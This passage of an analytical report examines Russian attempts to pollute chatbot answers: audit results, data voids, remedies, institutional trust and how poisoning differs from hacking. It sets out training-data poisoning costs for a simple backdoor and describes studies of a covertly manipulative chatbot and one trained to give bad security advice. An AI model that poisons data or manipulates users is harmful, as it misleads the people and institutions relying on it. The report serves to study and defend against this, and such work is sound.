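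The highest figures come from the Global Disinformation Index, which reported on Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large in October 2026. Its analysts chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover, then asked the models about them. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which the analysts say had not happened. They asked Mistral this eight times, and its answers ranged from a plain yes to saying it could find no evidence. If the analysts asked every question eight times, the 128 answers covered only 16 questions.

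The largest and most reassuring audit, described in Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), covered nearly 90,000 answers by five models to 6,000 questions. Software generated the questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of answers to questions about the propaganda agreed with it, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about the war.

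### Why the percentages differ

| Audit | Questions | Which answers count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false Pravda stories | Repeated the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, ten of them narrow | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Demos | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Endorsed the claim or treated it as legitimate debate | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
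| Greene and Shapiro | Questions based on Kremlin propaganda | Agreed with the propaganda | Under 10% |

Much of the disagreement disappears once the same rule applies to everyone. The Global Disinformation Index counts an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer goes on to question it. Claude, for example, attributed the capture of Volnoye to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Many editors would call that a good answer. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. As shares of all their answers, these come to

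$$0.70 \times 0.28 \approx 20\%, \qquad 0.71 \times 0.48 \approx 34\%.$$

Those rates are still high, but far below 70%. The Demos figure, by contrast, would rise from 16.6% to 47.5% if answers that left out the sanctions also counted as failures.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. Let $v$ be the share of questions that fall into a data void, and $r$ the rate at which a chatbot presents false claims as true. Then

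$$r = v\,r_{\text{void}} + (1-v)\,r_{\text{other}}.$$

Suppose a chatbot fails on 34% of questions about voids, as Mistral did, and on 1% of all others. An audit made up entirely of questions about voids would find a failure rate of 34%. If only one question in 50 concerned a void, the rate would be 1.7%. Nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of users' questions concern voids, which is why Alyukov and colleagues want the companies to publish summary data on how people use chatbots. Until they do, a newsroom can't use these percentages to work out how often its own staff will receive a false answer.

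Greene and Shapiro say earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. A small sample makes an estimate less precise but does not bias it upwards, and the 416 answers from Manchester and Bern produced the lowest figure. In the abstract of an earlier version of the study, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, they also blamed opaque methods of writing questions, which is the better explanation. Their own average covers so many questions that it could easily hide a much higher failure rate in the few about voids.

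Some audits count sources instead of claims. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that almost a fifth of answers about the war, from four chatbots in five languages, cited sources attributable to the Russian state. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian, so the language of a question seems to change which pages a chatbot finds. The rate did not rise before the vote, as it might have if a campaign had been flooding the web to influence the election. These figures are not directly comparable with counts of claims, because a chatbot may cite a source in order to dispute it.

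In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders directly asked chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. According to The Insider, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok provided it, while Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that some chatbots produced summaries even after opening pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions. These results are evidence about compliance with sanctions, since a person who asks for RT and receives it has not been deceived about the source.

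### Voids that somebody made

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear across all kinds of prompts, but the links appeared only in answers to narrow prompts. This is a weak test of retrieval pollution. A planted page can rarely outrank the world's newspapers on a widely covered subject, so competent pollution and an accidental shortage of other sources would produce the same pattern. The study also used only three broad prompts, too few to represent well-covered topics.

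Their second argument is stronger. They point out that the Pravda network republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while an operator trying to exploit voids would focus on obscure topics. This is evidence against careful targeting. But a network that republishes everything will still fill many voids without any targeting, because some of the stories it copies will have no other coverage.

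Some data voids exist because reporters happened to leave a gap, but anyone who invents an event also creates one, as happened with the Danish instructor in Kryvyi Rih and with DuckDuckGo's answer about Donald Trump and rabies. NewsGuard's Sadeghi also attributes chatbots' errors to data voids, so the two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest.

A data void and deliberate grooming can both lead a chatbot to cite the same link, so they are not mutually exclusive explanations. To find out whether a particular network's pages affect a chatbot's answers, researchers would have to ask it the same questions with and without those pages in its search results.

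### Testing the remedies

The Global Disinformation Index ran a small experiment of this kind to test exclusion lists. It gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Without the list, those sites turned up in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it, for one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions, at 10 and 13. Chance could easily produce a gap of ten percentage points in so small a test, so a modest benefit would have gone undetected. The test does show that a list can remove sites from a search without obviously improving the answer.

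Mistral's results suggest that blocking a list of state outlets is not enough, because many other sites repeat the outlets' claims. The analysts never saw Mistral read TASS, RT or Sputnik, but it presented claims as true more often than Claude, which did read them. Meta AI's refusal to fetch RT shows that a company can block a named outlet on request, but not whether Meta AI also avoids copies of RT's articles.

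Blocklists also have drawbacks. A diplomat may need to know what Russia's defence ministry announced this morning, and a chatbot that excludes Russian state media will be worse at telling her. A company can publicly cite EU sanctions as its reason for excluding RT, but excluding a commentary site that merely agrees with the Kremlin requires a political judgement. Blocking Reddit would discard millions of honest posts.

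Labeling a source keeps the information and tells the reader where it came from, but chatbots do this unreliably. Of the 30 answers in Alyukov and colleagues' audit that linked to a Pravda site without supporting its claim, only one identified the site itself as a source of disinformation. A third of them presented the site's story as one side of "conflicting reports". Labels on links also wouldn't cover anything Claude found through searches that leave no citation, and a site that copies TASS under a local-sounding name needs its own label. None of these audits tested whether readers pay attention to labels.

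How a model describes its sources seems to depend partly on the model. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports on an Estonian test of 60 models, in which Claude models came top and Mistral's finished in the bottom third. The models had no web search, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). When the Global Disinformation Index tested one Claude model and one Mistral model with search on, they repeated claims equally often, but Claude flagged or contradicted the claims in 60% of those answers and Mistral in 20%. The two tests used different questions, and a Claude model graded the Estonian test, though disinformation experts had checked its grading. Still, the results suggest that search largely determines whether a claim gets into an answer, and that a better model is more likely to warn the reader about it.

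Companies could also change how they rank pages, giving more weight to sources with a record of accuracy and less to a close match with the question. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, so a company can keep such sites out of its citations. 404 Media mentions a German court ruling that Google can be liable for what its AI summaries contain, which gives companies a financial reason to try. None of the studies here directly tested a change in ranking, and ranking cannot help when every page on a subject is bad. In that case, the chatbot would do better to tell the user that it found only one source, or no reliable ones. Google already displays warnings on some searches that hit a data void, but Alyukov and colleagues write that search engines do this inconsistently and that little is known about whether the warnings reach chatbots.

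The remaining option is to fill the void with reliable pages. NewsGuard's product for AI companies does a version of this. In NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, a staff member describes a demonstration in which the company replaced false articles in a model's sources with its own debunks. The model then debunked the claims, as expected, since by his account the debunks were its only data. A harder test would leave the false pages in place and check which version the model repeated. The method also works only for claims that NewsGuard has already examined.

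Correcting a hoax after it spreads takes a lot of work. Germain spent 20 minutes on his, and the correction took articles in several publications, which covered it because the story was funny. A false claim about one town's water would not attract that attention, and a fact-checker who took it up would spread it further. Publishing accurate information before anyone lies takes less work. If Ostrey's water authority had put its 2019 test results online, in plain language and on a page that search engines could index, the official's chatbot would have had at least one other page to draw on.

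## How polluted sources could cost AI outputs institutional trust

The audits of chatbot answers estimate how often a false claim reaches the person who asked. The harm it does depends on what that person does next. The ministry official who asks about Ostrey's water can paste the answer into a briefing, check it first, or ignore the chatbot and ring the water authority. A polluter can interfere with this choice by making answers wrong, or just by convincing officials that they are wrong.

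### When checking pays

Let $V$ be the value of a correct answer to the ministry, compared with doing without the chatbot, which counts as zero. A wrong answer that nobody notices costs $L$. Checking an answer costs $c$ and, for simplicity, catches every error. If a share $e$ of answers is wrong, the average value of an answer is

$$(1-e)V - eL \ \text{ if unchecked}, \qquad (1-e)V - c \ \text{ if checked}.$$

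The first term is the same in both, so checking is worthwhile when $eL$ is greater than $c$. The ministry doesn't know the rate $e$, so it has to act on what it believes $e$ to be.

In an invented case with $V = 10$, $L = 200$ and $c = 4$, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 4/200, or 2%. The ministry correctly believes that 1% of answers are wrong, so it uses them unchecked and gets an average of $9.9 - 2 = 7.9$ per answer.

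Then a rumour spreads that somebody has poisoned the chatbot, and the ministry believes that 3% of answers are wrong. At that rate an unchecked answer would be worth 3.7 and a checked one 5.7, so the ministry starts checking everything. But the rumour is false and the true rate is still 1%, so the ministry gets $9.9 - 4 = 5.9$. It has lost a quarter of the chatbot's value, although the model, its training data and the pages it retrieves haven't changed.

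Over 10,000 answers a year, the loss comes to 20,000. The rumour can cause this loss without any wrong answers. If the ministry kept trusting the chatbot, an attacker using real pollution would have to cause about 95 additional wrong answers to do the same damage, because each one costs 200 and forgoes a benefit of 10.

If the ministry has no practical way to check, its only alternative is to stop using the chatbot. It should do that once it believes the error rate is above $V/(V+L)$, or 4.8% here. If a false rumour pushed its estimate above that threshold, the ministry would lose the full 7.9 per answer.

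A rumour does this damage only if it moves an institution across its threshold. A court that would lose 2,000 from an unnoticed error should check whenever the error rate exceeds 0.2%, so it should be checking already. An office that uses a chatbot to suggest names for meeting rooms has so little to lose that no plausible rumour would make checking worthwhile. The institutions at risk are between these extremes and have decided that the chatbot is barely good enough to use unchecked.

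### Perception hacking

In 2020, Facebook called this kind of tactic a "perception hack". Axios' *Facebook warns of "perception hacks" undermining trust in democracy* (2020) reports that Nathaniel Gleicher, the company's head of security policy, argued that platforms had become better at catching covert networks early, and that operators were therefore exploiting the public's expectation of widespread interference to seem more influential than they were. Before the 2022 American midterm elections, Good Morning America reported a similar warning from the company, by then called Meta, which had seen no covert networks aimed specifically at those elections.

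Meta benefits if people believe that covert networks on its platforms have little effect, so it is not a neutral source. Still, the tactic of exaggerating a network's reach would work well against AI systems. A group could announce that it had planted thousands of pages in a model's training data, and the developer would struggle to disprove it without publishing that data. The Social Design Agency's leaked papers suggest that at least one contractor already counts alarmed news coverage among its successes.

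Accurate reporting can also make people raise their estimate of AI error rates by more than the evidence justifies. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (October 2026), the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli describes the website of a fake American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm created it, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. Navaroli writes that information a chatbot ingests becomes part of its training data, where the sources vanish. That can happen, but most crawled pages never get through a developer's filters. Her example is good evidence of an expensive attempt, but journalists can't use it to estimate how many answers changed, which a newsroom would need to know to decide whether to check more of them.

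In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and his colleagues warn that overstating manipulation carries its own risks. They cite research suggesting that panic about disinformation can lower trust in the media, make people more sceptical of credible content and increase support for repressive policies. They add that such panic may distract from more common abuses of AI, such as writing phishing emails. The research they cite concerns disinformation in general, so applying it to AI outputs is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

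Despite the warning, people still need to report real pollution, because a ministry that never hears of it will underestimate the error rate. How they report it matters. "Russia has infected ChatGPT" could mean an error rate of 1% or 50%, while "21 of 416 answers supported a false claim, on questions chosen to be difficult" gives an official a rough idea of how worried to be. The Soufan Center (2026), an American security research group, fears that mistrust could grow until audiences stop believing any source. That is a forecast, and vague headlines would do more to bring it about than specific ones.

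### The liar's dividend

Doubt about sources also helps people who are embarrassed by accurate evidence. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, people who learn how realistic AI fakes have become are more likely to believe a liar who dismisses a genuine recording as fake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read about a scandal involving a politician, who then falsely called the story misinformation, apologised, simply denied it or did not respond. In a summary for Brookings, two of the researchers report that the false claim of misinformation won more support than apologising or staying silent, and that it worked on people across the political spectrum. The claim could help by leaving people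 unsure what was true or by rallying supporters against the politician's opponents.

Williamson notes in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* that the tactic worked less well in these experiments when the scandal involved video evidence. But in an experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), reported in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, dismissing genuine audiovisual evidence as fake did appear to help a politician. Video evidence may now offer less protection against the tactic, but the two sets of experiments differ in more than their dates, so they do not establish a trend.

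None of these experiments involved a politician blaming a poisoned chatbot, but it is easy to see how a politician could. Suppose Ostrey's water authority really had hidden a cholera outbreak, and a chatbot correctly said so, citing minutes of a council meeting. The authority could reply that somebody had planted the story, and an editor who knew this happens might hold the article back. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence anyway, so discarding it would matter little, but it would be a serious loss if the same excuse persuaded the editor to discard the minutes.

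### How ordinary errors hide pollution

Models make so many mistakes of their own that one more wrong answer is poor evidence of sabotage. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark run by an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions about subjects such as law, health and business. It defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

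Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, reported how often models guessed wrongly when they did not give the correct answer. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

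These percentages leave out every question the model got right, so they are not the $e$ the ministry needs. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the published figures gives each model's wrong answers as a share of all questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
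| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Even the figures in the third column overstate the risk to a ministry, since the firm removed questions that had become too easy for the models.

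Suppose pollution made Opus 5.5 wrong on one more question in every 200. Its rate of wrong answers would rise from 17% to about 17.5%. Nobody would notice this among the much larger changes that have innocent causes. A user who saw only that the rate of wrong answers for Google's models had risen from 4% to 11% between Argon and Carbon might suspect sabotage, although Carbon also answered more questions correctly.

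A falsehood shared by several companies' chatbots is more informative. Alyukov and colleagues argue that different chatbots are unlikely to invent the same one independently. If four of them name the same nonexistent flight instructor, they probably drew on a common source, though the match does not show whether anyone planted the false name.

Institutions that rely on published error rates can also get the wrong number. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) treats 4.2% as the share of all factual questions on which the model hallucinates. Artificial Analysis defines the rate as a share of only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Since Voss says the model got at least 45% right, it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all the questions. Developers' own figures can also change. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*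 (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI quietly improved some of Astra's metrics and kept changing others after the launch.

### How errors change reliance

Court cases are the most visible evidence that professionals use unchecked AI answers even where an error is expensive. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases. The count is not an error rate, and it could have grown because more lawyers used AI or because more people were looking. It also includes only citations that somebody caught. Opposing lawyers have a stronger incentive to check citations than anyone has to check the footnotes of a government report. South Africa's government, for instance, did not catch the fabricated references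 in its draft AI policy before they reached journalists.

The evidence on how individuals respond to errors is clearer. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 49% of participants said that experiencing hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a minor loss of trust, and 31% a significant one. One participant trusted the information completely if it was "ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% if it had to be correct, which is close to how the decision model treats $L$. Some participants apparently lost trust during the survey because it showed them an example of a hallucination. If so, hearing about an error can be enough to reduce trust, as with the rumour. These are self-reports, however, and participants may behave differently.

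*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that measured behaviour. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the adviser was a language model that argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each conversation, participants learned the right answer. The fifth conversation tested how much they still relied on the model.

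When participants received this feedback, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two models were equally persuasive. Participants had not learned from the conversations alone which model to trust. The researchers chose questions that people find difficult and forbade participants from looking anything up, so a professional with time to check sources might do better. But an official who asks about an unfamiliar town would also find it hard to recognise a wrong answer, and may never find out that it was wrong.

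This result works against both kinds of attacker. One who pollutes a model to discredit it cannot count on users to notice the errors, and one who wants to steer users loses influence if they get reliable feedback. An attacker who only spreads a rumour of pollution doesn't need users to find errors themselves.

### Whether anyone has isolated the effect of deliberate pollution

None of these studies isolates the distrust that deliberate pollution causes, and no published study appears to have done so for an institution. In the closest experiment, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that secretly pursued a harmful objective through emotional manipulation. One group also saw an interface that labelled the manipulative passages and explained the hidden aim.

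The beliefs of people who saw the labels moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective. They also rated its advice as more biased and less usable, and the chatbot as less reliable and less ethical. Since both groups talked to a manipulative chatbot, the difference comes from the disclosure. But the distrust was justified, and the manipulation came from the chatbot's instructions rather than from planted web pages. The experiment also involved individuals seeking personal advice, so it is weak evidence about whether a hospital would stop using an honest chatbot after a scandal about another company's.

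A direct test would give working professionals a chatbot with either clean or polluted sources, and warn half of each group about poisoning. Any drop in reliance on the clean chatbot among those warned would show the effect of a false alarm. To isolate the effect of *deliberate* pollution, the researchers would also need to show two groups identical errors, telling one that the errors were accidents and the other that they were sabotage. People might react more strongly to sabotage because an attacker can choose the most damaging moment, or less strongly because they could blame the attacker instead of the product.

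### Trust that stays high when it should fall

An institution can also keep trusting a source after it gets worse. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to secure a work laptop using a cybersecurity chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it.

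Participants were most suspicious of advice to skip encryption or disable the screen lock, which conflicted with their intuition and knowledge. They generally accepted advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the false reason given, that a second program might catch what the first one missed, matched what they already believed. Institutions may likewise be least likely to check planted claims that agree with their assumptions.

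The study probably overstates how obedient people are at work. Participants thought they were testing a new product, had instructions to act on its advice, and had no internet access to look anything up. The proportions are also very rough because there were only 15 participants. Even so, Lit and colleagues show that several people made a real operating system less secure by changing its settings, which is stronger evidence than a survey answer.

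People may also trust a chatbot more than they would a colleague. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed advice from language models 83% of the time and advice from humans 65% of the time. A good track record also helped the models more than it helped the humans.

The invented ministry shows how the costs of the two mistakes compare.

| Believed error rate | True error rate | What the ministry does | Value per answer |
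|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Uses answers unchecked | 7.9 |
| 3%, after a false rumour | 1% | Checks everything | 5.9 |
| 1% | 3%, after unnoticed pollution | Uses answers unchecked | 3.7 |
| 1% | 10%, after unnoticed pollution | Uses answers unchecked | −11.0 |

A false alarm can lose this ministry at most 7.9 per answer, because the ministry's worst response is to give up the chatbot, but misplaced trust can lose it much more. No audit suggests that pollution has raised a chatbot's error rate to 10% across ordinary questions, though auditors have found rates above that on questions chosen because propagandists had spread false claims about the subject. A false alarm therefore does limited damage across all of an institution's questions, while misplaced trust does most of its damage on the few that propagandists have targeted.

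### What institutions can do

BISI's *AI-Driven Information Warfare*, from a small British think tank, describes a "verification paradox", in which organisations must either check everything and grind to a halt or accept contaminated information. The choice is less stark than that, because institutions can check selectively. Suppose that all the ministry's wrong answers fall within a tenth of its questions, such as those about small towns. If officials check only that tenth, the average cost of checking is 0.4 per answer and no error gets through:

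$$9.9 - 0.4 = 9.5.$$

That is better than using every answer unchecked (7.9) or checking them all (5.9). Real errors aren't confined this neatly, but they do cluster. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites work by Farquhar and colleagues showing that hallucinations concentrate where a model's knowledge runs out, and treats this as a reason to direct scepticism at particular kinds of content. Data voids also warrant scepticism.

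Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question several times. Wide variation suggests that the model is guessing. But a chatbot that retrieves the same planted page each time would tend to repeat the same false answer, so an institution should not treat a consistent answer as verified.

**Source checks** depend on the quality of the sources. If a check catches only half of all errors, it achieves half as much, so the ministry should start checking at an error rate of 4% instead of 2%. Finding the cholera story on six websites that copied each other would not confirm it, so an official has to open the cited page, find out who publishes it and trace the claim to a document or a witness. Alyukov and colleagues want media literacy training to include guidance on how to verify a claim, since encouraging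 scepticism alone can send people to untrustworthy sources.

**Sampling** lets the institution measure its own error rate instead of relying on a rumour or a benchmark. If the ministry checks a random tenth of its 10,000 answers, the value per answer falls from 7.9 to 7.7. It can then expect to find about 10 errors in the 1,000 checked answers if the true rate is 1%, and about 30 if the rate has risen to 3%, a difference that is hard to miss. A count of 10 would also make a true rate above the 2% threshold unlikely, so the ministry could carry on as before despite the rumour of poisoning. Officials who use the chatbot should see the results, since participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned whom to trust only when they were told the right answers.

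Random sampling will usually miss a narrow attack. If only one question in 10,000 concerns Ostrey's water, the sample has about a one in ten chance of including such a question. A rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.5% would also be hard to detect, because 15 errors instead of 10 could easily be chance. An institution can partly compensate by sampling more heavily from obscure or politically contested subjects, provided it reports those results separately, because mixing them in would make the chatbot look worse than it is.

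**Independent archives** can help resolve disputes over what a source contained and when. If two archives had copies by 2020 of the council minutes that accuse Ostrey's water authority, the authority will struggle to claim that somebody planted them last month. A page about a 2019 outbreak that first appears in archives in 2026 deserves a closer look, although archives miss many obscure pages. Archives also preserve planted pages, so they can help date a claim but can't show whether it is true. Courts and ministries benefit most from archives that neither party to a dispute controls.

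**Incident reporting** lets institutions find patterns that none could see alone, as fact-checkers did when they pooled the emails from Operation Overload. A useful report would record the question, the date, the model and the pages it cited, so that others could repeat the test and the provider could find out whether search or training caused the error. It should give the number of answers checked as well as the number found wrong. Without that total, a list of errors would grow as more people used chatbots, even if the chatbots were improving, and a polluter could quote it as proof of success.

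## How data pollution differs from hacking

When a chatbot gives a ministry a false answer, the provider may have to find out whether somebody broke into a system, planted text in public sources, or did neither. Planting text in public sources requires no break-in, which makes pollution attractive to an adversary and puts much of it outside the laws that governments use against hackers.

The intrusion at SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, contrasts with data pollution. Intruders broke into the system the company used to build its software and added their own code to official updates, which about 18,000 customers received in 2020. They then used this access to spy on about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. British and American authorities attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, and Russia denied it (Kurosaki, 2026, *The AI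 Sovereignty Paradox*). SolarWinds did not make AI models, but AI developers also depend on software, datasets and models they download from others.

| | Breaking in | Publishing bad material |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A stolen password, a software flaw or an insider | What any author or commenter has |
| Legality | A crime in most countries | Often lawful, though fraud, trademark or sanctions law may apply |
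| Cost | Skilled work before anything happens | Very little to publish, possibly a lot for a reliable effect |
| Precision | The intruder picks the system and the change | The publisher can't pick which model takes in the text |
| Delay | None once inside, though intruders often wait | A day or less through search, usually months through training |
| Detection | Hidden, but leaves logs and altered files | Pages are public, but their effect on a model is hard to see |
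| Attribution | Possible, often slow and disputed | Possible for operators, harder for sponsors, hardest for effects |
| Repair | Shut out the intruder and restore clean copies | Quick in a search index, slow in a trained model |

An intruder can check that a change has worked, but someone who publishes a false story about cholera in Ostrey can't control which crawler collects it or which filter keeps it. Even with a backdoor in the training data, the attacker decides what the trigger does, but not which company's model will contain it.

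Hacking and data pollution differ less in delay than they appear to. The altered SolarWinds updates circulated for months before a customer discovered the intrusion in December 2020, while a chatbot can repeat a planted page within a day.

### Hijacked domains and stolen accounts

Many attacks fall between data pollution and hacking. One way to classify them is to ask whose permission the attacker needed at each step and whether the attacker had it.

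Anyone who buys a lapsed domain has the seller's permission and doesn't break into anything. Carlini and colleagues found that such a purchase could cost $60 a year or less. The buyer still gains some of an intruder's precision, because they decide what later downloaders receive from that address. Similarly, a timed edit to Wikipedia violates the site's rules but requires no break-in, because the site lets anyone edit.

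Lookalike domains, which the Russian campaign Doppelgänger used extensively, are more deceptive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation* gives the example of washingtonpost.pm, registered to imitate washingtonpost.com. The operators had permission to use that address but not the newspaper's name.

If somebody instead steals the password of an editor at Ostrey's local newspaper and posts the cholera story there, the first step is a break-in and everything afterwards is pollution. The story gains the newspaper's reputation and its high place in search results. But the attacker has also committed a clear crime, left a record in the newspaper's logs and given its staff a reason to delete the story quickly. A crawler may still copy the story before they delete it. Stealing a domain from its owner has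 much the same advantages and risks.

### What an attacker's money buys

Publishing takes little time or money. The BBC's Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes on his hot-dog page. Doppelgänger posted thousands of disposable links on social media to lead readers to its articles. CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) traces hundreds of the domains to TNSecurity, a company registered at a London address where a "virtual office" costs about £40 a year.

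A reliable effect can cost far more. Suppose an attacker needs $n$ planted comments in a finished training corpus, each costs $c$ to post, and a share $s$ survives text extraction and filtering. Then

$$\text{cost} = \frac{n\,c}{s}.$$

Graf and colleagues' estimates for Dolma 3 imply that $s$ is about 4%. At an invented price of five cents a comment, posting enough comments for 250 to survive would cost about $320. If comments work as well as the documents in the original experiment, those 250 are enough for a simple backdoor.

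To shift a model's preference at the lowest poison rate at which Graf and colleagues measured an effect, an attacker would need to plant two million comments of 50 tokens each in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. The comments would cost about $2.6 million, but the price could be much lower if the number of planted texts matters more than their share of the corpus, as some of the experiments suggest. In the researchers' largest models, instruction tuning removed most of the shift.

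The attacker also doesn't know $s$. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, survival rates for the same text differed about 500-fold between filtering pipelines, so the cost could differ as much between developers. After paying, the attacker would have to wait for a new model and query it to find out whether anything had changed.

Organised campaigns also pay staff. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026) names three senior figures at the Social Design Agency whom Britain has sanctioned, and counts another 63 employees. A staff of that size suggests that a sustained campaign costs far more than a web page, although the agency's wage bill also covers much besides trying to influence AI systems.

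Planting a page in a data void is therefore cheap, and creating a simple backdoor probably is too. Nobody has shown that it is cheap to change a leading model's answers about a well-covered subject.

### How hidden operators came to light

A polluter can publish anonymously, but running hundreds of websites leaves evidence. VIGINUM, the French agency that exposed the Pravda network, found the server behind the network's French site by examining related sites aimed at Ukrainian cities. The IP addresses of those sites all began with the same three numbers, so the agency's analysts tried the French site's name at each of the 255 possible addresses in that range. One address responded, and it also hosted the network's other Western sites.

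TigerWeb, the Crimean company that built the network, had removed its logo and its founder's email address from the sites, but web archives had kept them. VIGINUM found another clue on the company's commercial website, where the city name "Luhansk" linked to a page whose address contained "lugansk-news.ru", one of the propaganda sites.

DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) independently confirmed the connection from archived pages. It also found a customer review of TigerWeb, posted under the name crimea-news.com, whose writer claimed to have ordered a Crimean news aggregator. The review could be from a real client, but some companies write their own reviews, so it is weak evidence that someone other than TigerWeb was in charge.

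Leaks have revealed details that hosting records cannot. The US Justice Department's September 2024 disclosures about the Social Design Agency referred to minutes taken by its founder, Ilya Gambashidze. According to Baker and Bengani, a leaked chat from that December lists questions for "Ilya", including why he had kept notes of every closed meeting on the international project. A spreadsheet of user names in the same leak showed that the Kremlin official Sofia Zakharova appeared in the chats as "Kristin Kiler". A contractor has to keep records and report to its client, which makes secrecy difficult even after one embarrassing leak.

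Suppliers are another weak point. CORRECTIV reports that the Canadian security company Hyas noticed unusually high malware activity at TNSecurity. Investigators of ordinary cybercrime and of propaganda may therefore come across the same companies.

Only some sponsors have been exposed. *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026) reports the EU's formal allegation that the Social Design Agency's major interference operations need approval from Sergey Kiriyenko, a senior official in Russia's presidential administration. The case against TigerWeb's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, is weaker. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643 concerning restrictive measures* (2025) sanctions him on the grounds that his company runs the network and that he therefore supports policies "attributable to the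 Government of the Russian Federation". His entry names no client or official who gave him orders and does not mention AI.

### From a page to an answer

Even a full confession from an operator would not prove that a given page caused a given chatbot answer. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* (2025) treats this causal link as established, describing the Pravda network's articles as part of major chatbots' training data. Its evidence is NewsGuard's audit of chatbots' answers, which cannot show whether an answer came from training data or live search.

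If an answer is based on search, the provider could come close to proving that a particular page affected it. The provider's logs should show which pages the model received, and its engineers could remove one page and ask the question again many times. If the answer is based on training, even the developer would struggle to prove this, because it would have to retrain the model without the page, and two training runs can differ slightly for reasons unrelated to any one page. Investigators at SolarWinds could point to the foreign code in the update, but no separate part of a model's weights corresponds to one web page.

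Earlier steps can be uncertain too. In December 2023, an account on French Wikipedia added two Pravda links to an article about a naval operation in the Red Sea, one day after the article appeared. VIGINUM could identify the account and the edit from Wikipedia's public history, but that history does not show whether the editor worked for anyone or had just found a convenient source.

### Computer-crime law and its limits

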